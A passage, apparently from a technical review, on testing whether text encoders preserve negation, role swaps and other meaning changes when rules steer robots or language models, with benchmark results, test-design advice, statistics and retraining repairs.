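Srivastava and Aqlan (2026), in *Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model*, tested the OpenVLA model in a simulated scene that allows ten tasks, so only the instruction determines which one the robot should do. OpenVLA completed the named task 78% of the time when told to do it, and in 79% of 120 trials when told not to, as in "do not put the bowl on the stove". In the other 21% of those trials it completed nothing, but this doesn't show that it obeyed the prohibition,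 because it also completed nothing in 22% of trials with ordinary instructions.

The word "not" did reach the model. A simple classifier could detect it from the activations with 100% accuracy at layer 4 and 76% at layer 28 (guessing would give 50%). But another classifier, trained to predict which task the robot would carry out, gave similar results with and without the "not". OpenVLA's final training used only ten instructions, none of them negated, so nothing in that training linked the word to the robot's actions. It is less clear whether the model could have complied, because the prohibitions didn't name anything else to do.

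Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Tell Robot What Not to Do*, used instructions that leave a permitted choice, such as "Give me a tool, except the knife". Their benchmark covers excluded objects, properties and locations, comparisons, and combinations of several exclusions. A trial counts as a success only if the robot completes the task and respects every exclusion. They tested three robot models after different kinds of training:

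| Model | Affirmative instructions, ordinary training | Negated instructions, ordinary training | Negated instructions, after training with negated demonstrations | Negated instructions, after training only added layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T | 71.09% | 1.05% | 68.85% | 57.75% |
| π₀ | 68.20% | 15.40% | 71.25% | 63.30% |
| π₀.₅ | 92.77% | 2.60% | 88.60% | 88.45% |

For the last column, the researchers froze the original model and trained only small inserted layers that change how it represents a negated instruction, using no new robot demonstrations. The frozen model then succeeded at most of the tasks, so it had already been able to do them. π₀.₅'s success rate rose from 2% to 98.75% on combined exclusions, and from 12.4% to 88.8% on negated instructions with a physical robot arm.

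These results favor a lack of training as the explanation. However, the method adapts a model to a chosen set of negated instructions, so the scores don't show how the robot would handle a prohibition outside that set.

Some robots also ignore changes that involve no negation. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) kept the scene the same and changed only the object named in the instruction. In simulation, four models still went for the original object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials, and for the newly named one in at most 13%. Linear probes on two of the models identified the new object almost perfectly. Robot datasets often pair each scene with a single task, so a model can succeed in training without using the instruction. When such a robot breaks a prohibition, it may be ignoring the instruction altogether rather than misreading the "not". A test of negation therefore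 needs a control that changes the instruction without using negation, which Srivastava and Aqlan's ten tasks provided.

### Robots and simulators with separate text encoders

Systems with a separate encoder are closer to a language model steered by a description, but they have been tested less on negation. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From Intention to Execution*, added negated phrases about irrelevant objects to robot instructions. Octo, a model with a separate pretrained text encoder, succeeded in about 1% of these trials. But its two versions succeeded in only 5.2% and 8.3% of trials on the benchmark's original tasks, so we can learn almost nothing about negation from this result.

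Checking whether the gripper approached the correct object is more informative, even if the robot then failed to pick it up. Fang and colleagues report this measure for π₀, which has no separate encoder. On matched tasks, the negated phrases lowered the rate of correct approaches from 95.9% to 71.9%. Mentioning an object to exclude it can evidently interfere with how the model follows an otherwise clear instruction.

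*DISC* (2026) describes a robot system much like Text-to-LoRA, in which a hypernetwork generates the robot's control network from a sentence embedding. Its success rate on 90 simulated tasks was 81.2% with BERT, 88.9% with CLIP and 94.3% with T5-small. *Decoupling Vision, Language, and Action for Efficient Multi-Task Robot Policies* (2026) tested reworded instructions, and there T5-base scored 44.5%, below BERT at 47.8%, while a newer encoder called NeoBERT reached 55.6%. The choice of encoder affects behavior, but no family of encoders is reliably best. Neither comparison involved negation, so a developer can't use these rankings to choose an encoder for prohibitions.

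*ECoSim* (Chen, Chang and colleagues, 2026) is another close parallel, from traffic simulation. A small encoder turns a command such as "turn left at the intersection" into 256 numbers, which scale and shift the activations of a frozen traffic model. Text brought the simulated cars closer to the intended paths, but drawn sketches helped more. The researchers attribute this to language being less precise about positions. They mainly measure distance from a recorded path, which can't distinguish a vague instruction from a misread one.

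### Reordered instructions

Abbas, Seraj and colleagues (2026), in *Same Goal, Different Words*, tested word order on three robot models that predict future camera images along with their actions. They described the same goal in two ways, for example:

- Move the mustard bottle so that the mustard bottle is to the right of the raisin box.
- Move the mustard bottle so that the raisin box is to the left of the mustard bottle.

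Across all goals, the robots reached the requested arrangement 12.2 percentage points less often when the instruction described it from the other object's side, as in the sentence about the raisin box. For that goal, success fell from 20 of 24 trials to 2.

One of the three, FLUX 3 Action, has a separate text encoder based on a vision-language model. The researchers asked that model directly what ten such instructions required. It answered correctly for all ten when the clause began with the object to be moved, but for only four when the clause began with the other object. In all six errors, it reversed the relation, so "right" became "left".

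This looks like a misreading that reached the robot's behavior, but the evidence is incomplete. The robot uses the encoder's internal vectors, whereas the test examined the encoder's answers to questions. Another model, Cosmos3 Nano, also did worse with the harder wording, although its language model had answered all ten text-only questions correctly. Abbas and colleagues do not claim to have found the cause of the robots' failures.

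### How much carries over to steered language models

The direct evidence for language models consists of one experiment by Castillo and colleagues, in which negated descriptions steered MANCELLE-3B toward the concept they negated. Inability to suppress concepts can't explain this result, since reversing the control settings did suppress them. The encoder may have misread the descriptions, since its similarities favored the concept, and the learned correction may also have failed because it had no training on suppression. There appears to be no published test of negated descriptions for systems that generate adapters or steering vectors with a trained network, such as Text-to-LoRA and HyperSteer.

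Similarity rewards are the closest match for MANCELLE-3B without its correction, because both rely on cosine similarity alone. The match isn't exact, since MANCELLE-3B compares text with text and its encoder did not learn from image captions.

Image generators are a better guide to FLAS, which also uses attention over all the token vectors and learned mainly from descriptions of what should appear. Their failures suggest that access to the token "not" won't be enough for FLAS to handle negation unless training teaches it to use that token. The effect will probably differ in size for FLAS, because an image generator has to give a cup some color, whereas a language model can usually avoid a topic by writing about something else.

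The robot results support the same point about training, but their numbers transfer even less well. OpenVLA's final training covered ten instructions, compared with about 16,000 concepts for HyperSteer and FLAS. A language model has also been trained on far more prohibitions in ordinary text, so its failures are less likely to come from an inability to comply. That training may not help when the prohibition is given as an adapter or a steering vector, which the model has never had to interpret as a prohibition.

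OpenVLA also illustrates how steering can fail even if the encoder and readout are both correct. Srivastava and Aqlan tried to change the robot's goal by editing the model's activations. Adding a fixed vector to the instruction's tokens at layer 8 redirected the robot in 12 of 18 trials. Fixed vectors at layers 12 to 20 and edits made only once before the robot chose its actions redirected it in none of 158 trials. By then, information about the goal had moved from the instruction's tokens to later positions. A steering vector for a language model could likewise represent "do not recommend doses" correctly but have no effect because it is added at the wrong layer or position. To check for this, a developer can compute a vector from example replies that avoid doses, without using the encoder, and inject it at the same place. If that vector doesn't change the replies either, replacing the encoder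 won't help.

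## Building and scoring a test of the encoder

Most published benchmarks test either the embedding or the final behavior, but a developer has to trace a rule from one to the other to find where it goes wrong. Much of the work is writing the test texts, because badly matched texts can make a poor encoder look good or a usable one look unusable.

### Writing the pairs

Testing should start with the rules whose misreading would do the most harm. Each rule needs a second version in which one small change alters the meaning. It also needs two controls that keep the original meaning, one with the words reordered and one with different words.

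| Operator | Rule | Changed meaning | Same meaning, reordered | Same meaning, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | Do not recommend doses. | Recommend doses. | Doses: do not recommend them. | Stay silent on how much medicine to take. |
| Roles | The assistant defers to the doctor. | The doctor defers to the assistant. | To the doctor the assistant defers. | The AI yields to the physician. |
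| Order | Ask before deleting. | Delete before asking. | Before deleting, ask. | Get permission first, then erase. |
| And / or | Be brief and formal. | Be brief or formal. | Be formal and brief. | Write short replies in an official tone. |
| Exception | Discuss medicines except sedatives. | Discuss medicines including sedatives. | Except for sedatives, discuss medicines. | Talk about any drug that isn't a sedative. |
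| Double negation | Do not withhold overdose warnings. | Withhold overdose warnings. | Overdose warnings: do not withhold them. | Tell patients when an amount is dangerous. |

Another control keeps the form of the rule but changes its topic, as in "Do not recommend films". Encoders react strongly to a change of topic, so the distance this control produces gives a scale for the other distances.

Some partners should contain "not" without forbidding the behavior, such as "Recommend doses not listed on the label". *Thunder-NUBench* (So, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar contrast to test more than the detection of surface cues. It compares the standard negation of a sentence with local negations, contradictions and paraphrases. CondaQA, one of the benchmarks that Tan and Blanco used, pairs each passage containing a negation with three edited versions. One paraphrases the passage, one changes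 what the negation applies to, and one removes the negation.

Recording how each partner was made makes failures easier to diagnose. *Not another Negation Benchmark* (Truong, Cohn and colleagues, 2022) labels the type of negation in its items and the edit that produced each altered sentence. With these two columns in a spreadsheet, a developer can later see, for example, that most failures involve "unless".

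A hospital should also test pairs that weaken an obligation, such as "must ask the doctor" and "should ask the doctor", and pairs that change a quantity, such as "for two days" and "for two weeks". *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* audited a safeguard that used cosine similarity to flag rewritten instructions whose meaning had changed. The safeguard flagged none of 56 altered instructions, including one that turned "withhold the study drug" into "administer the study drug". Its scores were least reliable for changes from "must" to "should" and for altered numbers or units, and closer to chance for negation.

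### Balancing word overlap

Reversals usually share more words with the original than paraphrases do, and *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* measured how much this can distort a test. It used AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen pair with the same meaning has a higher similarity than a randomly chosen pair with opposite meanings. Random guessing would score 0.5. When reversals shared many words with the original and paraphrases shared few, AUROC was exactly 0 in 13 of 18 combinations of encoder and task. A developer using this unbalanced test would have rejected all the encoders, but the same encoders scored between 0.440 and 0.815 when both kinds of pair had the same word overlap.

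The remedy is to give each rule four partners. For "Do not recommend doses", they could be:

| | Mostly the same words | Different words |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | Do not ever recommend doses. | Stay silent on how much medicine to take. |
| Opposite meaning | Do recommend doses. | Advise on how much medicine to take. |

Word overlap is the number of distinct words two texts share, divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. The two partners on the left have overlaps of 0.80 and 0.75 with the rule, and the two on the right share no words with it. A developer should check this balance before running any encoder. The first handwritten collection for the audit failed the check, with overlaps of 0.72 and 0.52 in groups that should have matched.

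The right-hand column also allows a pairwise test like NevIR's. The encoder passes an item if it places "Do not recommend doses" closer to "Stay silent on how much medicine to take" than to "Advise on how much medicine to take", and does the reverse for "Recommend doses". Random guessing passes 25% of items. "Stay silent" contains no negation word, so an encoder can't pass by matching the word "not" in both sentences.

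### Checking the paraphrases

Language models can write the reworded controls, but people have to check them. *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)* (Frank and Afli, 2026) uses a language model to rewrite the texts in existing embedding benchmarks, for example by paraphrasing, expanding, summarizing or translating them, and measures how the scores change.

To choose the model, Frank and Afli ran 16 candidates through automatic checks for faults such as unchanged text, the wrong language or leaked instructions. The five models with the fewest errors then each rated the texts that all five had rewritten. The winner, a version of Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters, had an error rate of 3.0%. Three people then rated 100 examples of each of eight kinds of rewriting for quality and fluency, giving 4,800 ratings in total. Frank and Afli accepted a kind of rewriting if its average rating was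 at least 3 out of 5.

A test of rules needs a stricter standard for paraphrases. The paraphrases averaged 4.07 for quality with a standard deviation of 1.07, so some were poor. A few bad paraphrases have little effect on the score of a large benchmark, but each item counts for more in a small test, and a paraphrase that loses a "not" reverses the correct answer for its item.

Negated sentences are especially risky to reword. *Paraphrasing in Affirmative Terms Improves Negation Understanding* (2024) gives examples of automatic rewordings that dropped part of the meaning. One original sentence described young people who "cannot understand Japanese" and use only the Ryukyuan languages, and the rewording left out that they don't understand Japanese. Current models probably make fewer such errors, but checking for them takes little time. Two reviewers can read each rule next to its rewording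 and decide whether an assistant could obey one while breaking the other, and the item stays only if both say no. The reviewers should be people the developer knows, since Frank and Afli found signs that some of their paid crowd workers had used AI to do the rating.

Each rule needs several rewordings, because encoders react differently to rewording and a test with one wording per rule could favor the wrong encoder. HTEB's rewriting lowered scores on English datasets by an average of 4.6 points across 11 encoders, even without the translations. With translations included, NV-Embed-v2 fell from first place to fourth.

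Many encoders expect an instruction in front of the text, and the choice of instruction also affects their scores. HTEB kept the instruction fixed, whereas Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026), in *One prompt is not enough*, tried about 40 reasonable instructions per task with six encoders on 11 datasets. The standard deviation of the scores was typically 2% to 6% of their average, but reached 30% to 45% for some combinations of encoder and task. They could move any of the six encoders into first place, including the one that normally came last, by giving it its best instructions and the others their worst.

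All six encoders had at most 0.6 billion parameters, so larger ones may vary less. A developer who is still comparing encoders should run each with several instructions and report the range of scores.

### Measuring the embedding

The first measurement compares the effect of the negation with that of a new topic:

relative shift = [1 − cos(rule, negated rule)] / [1 − cos(rule, same rule on another topic)]

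Suppose that "Do not recommend doses" has a cosine similarity of 0.94 to "Do recommend doses" and 0.70 to "Do not recommend films". The relative shift is then (1 − 0.94) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.20. Using this measure, Kuan and Lee found that negation moved CLAP's embeddings 30% as far as a change of content did, and WAVE-7B's 12% as far. For embeddings of length 1, 1 − cos is half the squared straight-line distance, so a relative shift of 0.20 corresponds to a straight-line distance ratio of √0.20, or about 45%. A report should state which of the two ratios it gives.

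No single value is correct, because a rule and its negation share a topic. The controls show how far a harmless edit moves the embedding in the same encoder. If "Do not ever recommend doses" has a similarity of 0.97 to the rule, its relative shift is 0.10. The negation then moves the embedding twice as far as a harmless edit with about the same word overlap, so the embedding reflects the change in meaning. If the negation's shift were also 0.10, similarity could not distinguish the negation from the harmless edit.

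Kuan and Lee built their paraphrases similarly, by reversing the order of the sounds and replacing "no" with "without", so the paraphrases kept nearly all the words. Word overlap therefore doesn't explain why "with thunder" was as close to "with no thunder" as a paraphrase was.

The relative shift works for every operator in the table, but it doesn't show whether the embedding moved in a useful direction. The pairwise test does show this if the readout works by similarity. For a trained readout, the developer should add the probes for what is negated.

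### Measuring the control signal

The developer makes the second measurement after the readout, on the unit settings, steering vector or adapter that the target model will receive. In a system with labeled units, such as MANCELLE-3B, the developer can look up the sign of the unit for the forbidden behavior. If the sign is positive under both "Recommend doses" and "Do not recommend doses", the prohibition has already failed.

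When signals are unlabeled, the developer can compare the directions in which two rules shift them. The developer subtracts a neutral signal from the signal for each rule. The neutral signal can be the one the system sends with no specification or, if the system always needs a specification, the average signal over many unrelated rules. The cosine similarity of the two differences then shows whether the rules push the model the same way. In an invented example with three numbers per signal, "Recommend doses" shifts the signal by (0.6, 0.3, 0) and the prohibition shifts it by (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). The cosine similarity is 0.94, so the prohibition acts almost like a request to recommend doses.

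LoRA adapters need one precaution, because many different pairs of the matrices A and B have the same product. For any invertible matrix R,

(AR)(R⁻¹B) = AB

The developer should therefore compare the products, not A and B separately.

A negative cosine suggests that the encoder has handled a prohibition correctly, but the signal could still point away from doses in a useless direction. A signal computed from example replies that avoid doses is a better reference. For the other operators, the pairwise test works on signals as it does on embeddings. For example, the signal for "The assistant defers to the doctor" should be closer to the signal for its rewording than to the signal for the swapped rule.

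Even a good reference can't replace a test of behavior, because Castillo and colleagues also steered replies successfully with settings that hardly resembled their reference.

### Measuring behavior under four conditions

The third measurement is how often the target model does what the rule forbids. It uses the same user requests under four conditions: no specification, "Recommend doses" given through the encoder, "Do not recommend doses" given through the encoder, and the same prohibition given as an ordinary prompt. The rates below are invented and assume 200 requests per condition, with one reply to each. The third condition has three possible outcomes.

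| Condition | Replies that recommend a dose | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No specification | 20% | 15% to 26% |
| "Recommend doses" through the encoder | 80% | 74% to 85% |
| "Do not recommend doses" through the encoder: inversion | 65% | 58% to 71% |
| "Do not recommend doses" through the encoder: omission | 20% | 15% to 26% |
| "Do not recommend doses" through the encoder: compliance | 3% | 1% to 6% |
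| "Do not recommend doses" as a prompt | 4% | 2% to 8% |

At 65%, the prohibition makes the model recommend doses more than three times as often as it would with no specification. At 20%, it has no visible effect. At 3%, it works. Someone who looked only at the two encoder conditions might take a fall from 80% to 65% as partial success, but the condition without a specification shows that the hospital would have been better off sending nothing. The three outcomes can also be put on one scale:

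effect = (rate under "do not" − rate with no specification) / (rate under "do" − rate with no specification)

The inverted result gives (65 − 20) / (80 − 20) = 0.75, so the prohibition has three quarters of the effect of the request. Omission gives 0 and compliance gives −0.28. Complete suppression would give −0.33, the lowest value possible with these rates.

The prompt condition uses the same target model, requests and sentence, and changes only how the sentence reaches the model. The 4% result in this condition shows that the model understands the prohibition and can answer patients without recommending doses. If the model then fails when the prohibition arrives through the encoder, the fault is in the encoder, the readout or the way the signal enters the model. The first two measurements help distinguish these possibilities.

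If the prompt fails too, the model may be unable to comply, or it may be bad at following prompts. Castillo and colleagues steered Pythia-2.8B, an older model they had trained as a chatbot, by naming concepts in the prompt. Its concept score was 0.45 out of 2, compared with about 0.28 without steering. After further training on replies to prompts that named the concept, it scored 1.61 on concepts it had not been trained on. The model could evidently express the concepts but had not learned to do so when a prompt named them.

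The topic control is a fifth condition. "Do not recommend films" should leave the rate for doses at about 20%. If the rate falls to 8%, the system is reacting to prohibitions in general. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) includes a similar control in its comparison of steering methods. That control is a steering vector computed after randomly shuffling which examples express the concept.

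The test needs a different observable behavior for each operator. For "Ask before deleting", the developer can check the action log to see whether the assistant asked before it deleted anything. For "The assistant defers to the doctor", the requests have to include disagreements between the assistant and the doctor. For "Be brief and formal", the developer has to score whether each reply meets both conditions, because separate averages for brevity and formality would hide replies that meet only one.

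### Requests, strength and side effects

The effect of a prohibition can only be measured if the model would otherwise break it. If the model recommends doses in 2% of replies with no specification, even perfect compliance is hard to detect. With 200 replies per condition, the interval for 2% runs from about 1% to 5%, which overlaps the interval of 0% to 2% for no violations. The requests should therefore invite the behavior, as when a patient asks how many tablets to take.

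Earlier tests of suppression followed this principle. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) rewrote its requests so that ordinary replies would contain the concept, then compared steering with a prompt that told the model to avoid the concept, and found that prompting worked best. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) suppressed a model's habit of verifying an answer from several perspectives. The habit fell from 13 occurrences per response without steering to 9 with it, a drop that could not have been detected without the unsteered count.

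*AxBench* (2025), the benchmark behind several systems described above, cannot replace such a test because its negative examples for each concept show the model's unsteered behavior, not a deliberate effort to avoid the concept.

Steering too weakly can also produce a false omission. Descriptions passed through MANCELLE-3B's encoder gave a concept score of 0.31 at strength 2, barely above the unsteered 0.28, and 1.14 at strength 6. A prohibition tested at strength 2 would have appeared to do nothing, regardless of how the encoder had represented it. The developer should first find a strength at which "do X" clearly works, using rules and requests that are not in the test. Yang and colleagues chose strengths on their full evaluation set and acknowledge that this may make the results somewhat optimistic.

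Too much strength causes the opposite problem. In one of Castillo and colleagues' comparisons, a steering vector gave Pythia-2.8B a concept score of 1.11 but a fluency score of only 0.03 out of 2. The model's replies were mostly repeated words related to the concept. A similar breakdown under a prohibition on recommending doses would count as perfect compliance, because nonsense contains no recommendations. The developer therefore has to check that replies are fluent and still answer the patient. An assistant that stops discussing medicines has also failed, because the hospital asked it to explain them.

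### Judging the replies

A language model usually has to decide which replies break the rule. As with generated pictures, the model should be asked an affirmative question, here "Does this reply recommend a dose?", and code should count "yes" as a violation. *NegT2IBench* compared eight vision-language judges with human labels, using a scale on which 0 is chance agreement and 100 is perfect. Agreement fell by 1.3 to 18.8 points when the questions about negated statements used negated wording. Kuan and Lee used a model to confirm that sounds were absent, but asked it only whether a sound was present. A human annotator agreed with 445 of the model's 460 findings of absence.

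Judges also make ordinary errors, which matter most when violations are rare. Castillo and colleagues compared their judge with people on 150 replies. Among 60 replies that people considered free of the concept, the judge found it in 15, or 25%. Among 90 replies in which people saw the concept, the judge found it in 78, or 87%. If a judge with these error rates assessed replies with a true violation rate r, it would report

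r × 0.87 + (1 − r) × 0.25

If the true violation rate were 3% of replies, the report would show 27%. If the true rate were 20%, it would show 37%.

People agreed exactly with one another on only 54% of paired ratings, slightly less often than they agreed with the judge, so some of the disagreement comes from the vague question of whether a reply reflects a concept. It is easier to decide whether a reply recommends a dose, but people should still label a sample of replies from every condition before anyone trusts the judge's rates.

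### How many pairs

Suppose that an encoder passes 60 of 200 items in the pairwise test. Its score is 30%, which looks better than the 25% of random guessing. The Wilson method gives a 95% interval for a share p of n items:

[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

With p = 0.30 and n = 200, the interval runs from about 24% to 37%. It includes 25%, so the result is compatible with guessing. The test would need about 290 items for the interval around a score of 30% to exclude 25%. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting that an encoder with a true score of 30% does better than guessing, the developer would need about 600 items.

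Beating 25% is also a weak standard, since an encoder that passes 30% of the items still fails 70%. A developer who wants to rely on the encoder needs to know how often it could fail. Even if it passes all 200 items in a test, the lower limit on its pass rate is 98%, so its true failure rate could be nearly 2%.

These calculations treat the items as independent, but ten wordings of one rule tend to pass or fail together. If each rule has m wordings and their results have a correlation of ρ, the test is worth only

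n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent items. With 20 rules, ten wordings each and a correlation of 0.5, 200 items are worth about 36, and the interval for 30% widens to about 18% to 46%. With 100 rules and two wordings each, the same 200 items are worth 133. More rules therefore help far more than more wordings. A short specification can't supply 100 rules, so the developer has to write others of the same kind on different topics, and should still report the results for the real rules one by one.

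*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* shows how much this matters in a small test. It compared ten reversals with ten paraphrases, and the reversals always had the higher similarity. If the 20 results were independent, a separation this complete in either direction would occur by chance with probability

2 / C(20, 10) ≈ 0.00001

But each of the ten original sentences supplied one reversal and one paraphrase, so chance could only swap the two within each pair. That makes the probability 2 / 2¹⁰, or about 0.002, which is still convincing but almost 200 times the earlier figure.

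A bootstrap is a simple way to respect the grouping. The developer draws rules at random with replacement, keeps all the wordings of each drawn rule, recalculates the score and repeats this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of these scores gives a 95% interval. To compare two encoders or conditions, the developer should use the same rules for both in each draw. When Castillo and colleagues did this by concept, a lead of 0.11 over prompting had an interval from about 0 to 0.23, so the lead could have been noise. Repeated runs on the same items don't add items either. Frank and Afli averaged their three runs before testing for differences.

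Each operator also needs a separate score. If an encoder passes 90% of the items for each of five operators but none for exceptions, its average is still 75%. Splitting 200 items among ten kinds of change leaves only 20 for each, and the interval for 6 passes out of 20 runs from 15% to 52%. It is better to test fewer operators with more items each, starting with those the specification uses.

### Passes that mean little

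A keyword program can pass many tests of negation. If every prohibition in the test contains "not", "no" or "never", a few lines of code that look for these words will sort the rules correctly. The developer should run such a program, along with one that counts shared words, and report both scores next to the encoder's. If the keyword program passes 90% of the items, an encoder's score of 90% shows only that it registers negation words. Adding items where "not" doesn't signal a prohibition, or prohibitions without a negation word, such as "stay silent", will lower the program's score.

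Texts by a system's own developers can also inflate results. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* tried to repair its safeguard with a rule that combined cosine similarity and word overlap, and fitted this rule to its balanced set of texts. The average of the rule's accuracy on altered and on faithful instructions was 75.0% on a second set, but 53.3% on a third set written without access to the project's other texts or its code. That is close to the 50% expected from guessing, although the study had predicted that the repair would succeed. Someone who hasn't seen the training data should therefore write part of the test, and the developer should keep these wordings, and some whole rules, out of training and tuning.

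A low average similarity between rules and their negations also doesn't show that an encoder handles negation, because paraphrases might score even lower, for example 0.55 on average against 0.60 for negations. The audit also found that the best similarity threshold for separating agreement from reversal differed by 0.11 to 0.56 between pairs with many shared words and pairs with few, so no fixed cutoff is reliable. A high probe score isn't sufficient either, because the system's readout may not use the information the probe found.

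### From results to causes

The table applies to one operator at a time. X is the behavior, such as recommending doses, and the first three columns describe the replies. For operators other than negation, the changed partner replaces "do X". Each row gives the most likely cause, which determines where a repair should start.

| "Do X" through the encoder | "Do not X" through the encoder | "Do not X" as a prompt | Embedding and control signal | Most likely cause |
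|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | No effect | Complies | Any result | The steering is too weak or enters the model at the wrong place; the test says nothing yet about negation |
| Works | Inversion or omission | Complies | Pairwise test and probes fail | The encoder lost the negation or what it applies to |
| Works | Inversion or omission | Complies | Probes succeed, but the signal resembles the one for "do X" | The readout doesn't use information that the embedding contains |
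| Works | Omission | Complies | The signal matches a reference that suppresses X | The signal is too weak at the current strength |
| Works | Omission | Complies | The signal matches the reference, but the reference doesn't suppress X either | The target model can't act on suppression through this channel |
| Works | Inversion or omission | Fails | Any result | The target model can't comply or follows prompts poorly; a signal that suppresses X would rule out inability |
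| Works | Complies only with familiar wordings | Complies | The signal is wrong for new wordings | The encoder or readout learned the training templates |
| Works | Complies, but "do not Y" suppresses X as well | Complies | Signals for unrelated prohibitions look alike | The system reacts to the negation word, whatever it applies to |

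## Choosing a repair

A developer can repair the encoder, the embedding, the readout, the target model's input or the rule itself. The best choice depends on where the tests found the fault and on how much data and computing power the developer has available.

### Retraining the encoder on harder examples

Ordinary contrastive training lacks texts that share their words but differ in meaning, so the most direct repair is to add them. NegCLIP's developers added captions with swapped words, which helped most with captions that join things with "and". In FACTOR-Bench, a test from *Similarity Is Not Logic*, a model chooses which of two captions is true of a picture. On "and" captions, NegCLIP scored 96.0% and CLIP scored 68.7%. On "neither" captions, they scored 55.2% and 54.4%, both close to the 50% expected from guessing.

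Alhamoud and colleagues made similar training data for negation from about ten million captioned pictures. For each picture, a language model listed objects that the caption mentioned and objects that would suit the scene but were missing. After an object detector had checked both lists, the language model wrote three new captions that each ruled out a missing object. A second dataset gave every picture one true caption and three false ones. Training on both minimized

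loss = α × (ordinary contrastive loss) + (1 − α) × (loss for choosing among the four captions)

The researchers report gains of 10 percentage points in recall on negated queries and 28 percentage points in multiple-choice accuracy. The two gains come from different models. Recall here is the share of queries for which the labeled picture is in the top five results.

| Model | Extra training data | Recall, ordinary captions | Recall, negated captions | Multiple choice |
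|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | None | 54.8% | 48.0% | 39.2% |
| CLIP | Ordinary captions | 58.8% | 54.5% | 34.7% |
| CLIP | Negated captions | 58.5% | 57.8% | 47.3% |
| CLIP | Negated captions and choices | 54.2% | 51.9% | 54.4% |
| NegCLIP | None | 68.7% | 64.4% | 28.6% |
| NegCLIP | Negated captions and choices | 69.0% | 67.0% | 56.2% |

CLIP's recall on negated queries rose by 9.8 points, but extra training on ordinary captions alone raised it by 6.5, so the negations account for only about a third of the gain. NegCLIP had the 28-point gain in multiple-choice accuracy, but its recall on negated queries rose by just 2.6 points. Raising multiple-choice accuracy further reduces recall on ordinary captions. With α = 0, CLIP reached 59.4% accuracy, but its recall on ordinary captions fell to 33.9%.

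### Why retrained models still fail a polarity test

*Similarity Is Not Logic* also describes a simpler test. Given the query "no X", a model should score a picture without X above a picture with X. Random scores would pass 50% of the time.

| Model | Correct order for "no X" |
|---|---|
| CLIP | 11.2% |
| NegCLIP | 9.3% |
| ConCLIP | 17.2% |
| CLIP with the negated captions and choices | 12.7% |
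| NegCLIP with the negated captions and choices | 10.9% |
| NegationCLIP | 19.0% |

Five of these six models had extra training, yet all of them usually prefer the picture that contains the excluded object. This is compatible with better multiple-choice scores because the two tests make different comparisons. A multiple-choice question fixes the picture and compares captions, while the polarity test fixes the caption and compares pictures. Here are some invented similarities:

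| | Picture with a bicycle | Picture without a bicycle |
|---|---|---|
| "A bicycle" | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| "No bicycle" | 0.25 | 0.22 |

This model chooses the right caption for both pictures, since 0.28 is more than 0.25 and 0.22 is more than 0.20. But for the query "no bicycle", it ranks the picture with the bicycle first, by 0.25 to 0.22. The word "no" only has to weaken the effect of the bicycle for the model to choose the right caption, but it has to reverse that effect for the model to rank the pictures correctly. The retrained NegCLIP shows the same pattern in practice, scoring 77.3% on FACTOR-Bench questions like "bicycle" or "no bicycle" and 10.9% on the polarity test.

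The gain in recall doesn't require a reversal either, because a model can improve by giving the denied object no weight. Alhamoud and colleagues built their queries by adding a denial to an ordinary caption, and the caption alone is usually enough to find the picture. Ignoring the denied object doesn't help with "no X", which contains nothing else to search for.

Using a behavioral specification is closer to the polarity test, because the specification stays fixed while a readout or reward ranks possible behaviors. A monitor's task is closer to multiple choice when it decides which description fits a finished reply. A developer choosing a retrained encoder should check which of these comparisons its published scores measure.

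### Contrastive triples for text encoders

Retraining has worked better for encoders that compare text with text. Truong and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite each of about 31,000 sentences in six ways. Four rewrites negated the sentence, using "not", words like "no" and "never", affixes such as "non-", or a verb with the opposite meaning. The other two hedged it, for example with "reportedly". They then trained on 248,000 triples, each made up of a sentence, a hedged version and a negation, to move the sentence's embedding closer to the hedged version and further from the negation.

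The retrained encoder passed 40.6% of NevIR pairs, up from 8.1% for its starting point, all-mpnet-base-v2. This is evidence of real reversals, although the encoder still failed most pairs. The variety of the training pairs mattered more than their number. Retraining all-mpnet-base-v2 on about 80,000 pairs with simpler negations raised the NevIR pass rate to only 18.1% and lowered the score on the exclusion test ExcluIR from 69.3% to 46.8%.

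The repair made ordinary search worse, lowering the average score across standard retrieval tasks from 43.1 to 35.8. Adding hedged sentences limited the damage somewhat. On a smaller set of tasks, the retrieval score fell from 48.5 to 30.9 with negations alone and to 34.6 with hedged sentences added. This loss is acceptable in a system that uses the encoder only for specifications, but a system that also searches documents may need two encoders.

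Training an encoder to match rules with hedged versions of themselves is risky because it teaches the encoder that the two mean nearly the same thing. The embedding of "The assistant must ask the doctor" may then move closer to that of "The assistant should probably ask the doctor". A developer who needs that distinction should use checked paraphrases as the matching texts and include the weakened rules as negative examples.

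Retraining also changes the embedding space that the rest of the system depends on. A hypernetwork trained on the old embeddings has to be retrained on the new ones, and MANCELLE-3B would need new embeddings for its unit descriptions and a new correction. Retraining the encoder is therefore most worthwhile when probes fail, because then no readout can make up for the encoder's failure.

### Adjusting the finished embedding

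If the embedding does contain the distinction, a developer can make it count for more without retraining anything. Cao gives each dimension of the embedding a weight. The method needs triplets of a text, a paraphrase and a negation, and works in three steps:

1. Cosine similarity is a sum with one term for each dimension. For each dimension k, subtract its term in the similarity between the text and the negation from its term in the similarity between the text and the paraphrase.
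2. Average the differences over all triplets and divide by the largest average. Call the result vₖ. It is positive if the dimension helps to tell paraphrases from negations.
3. Multiply dimension k of every embedding by

wₖ = exp(a vₖ) / Σⱼ exp(a vⱼ)

where a sets how strongly the weights differ.

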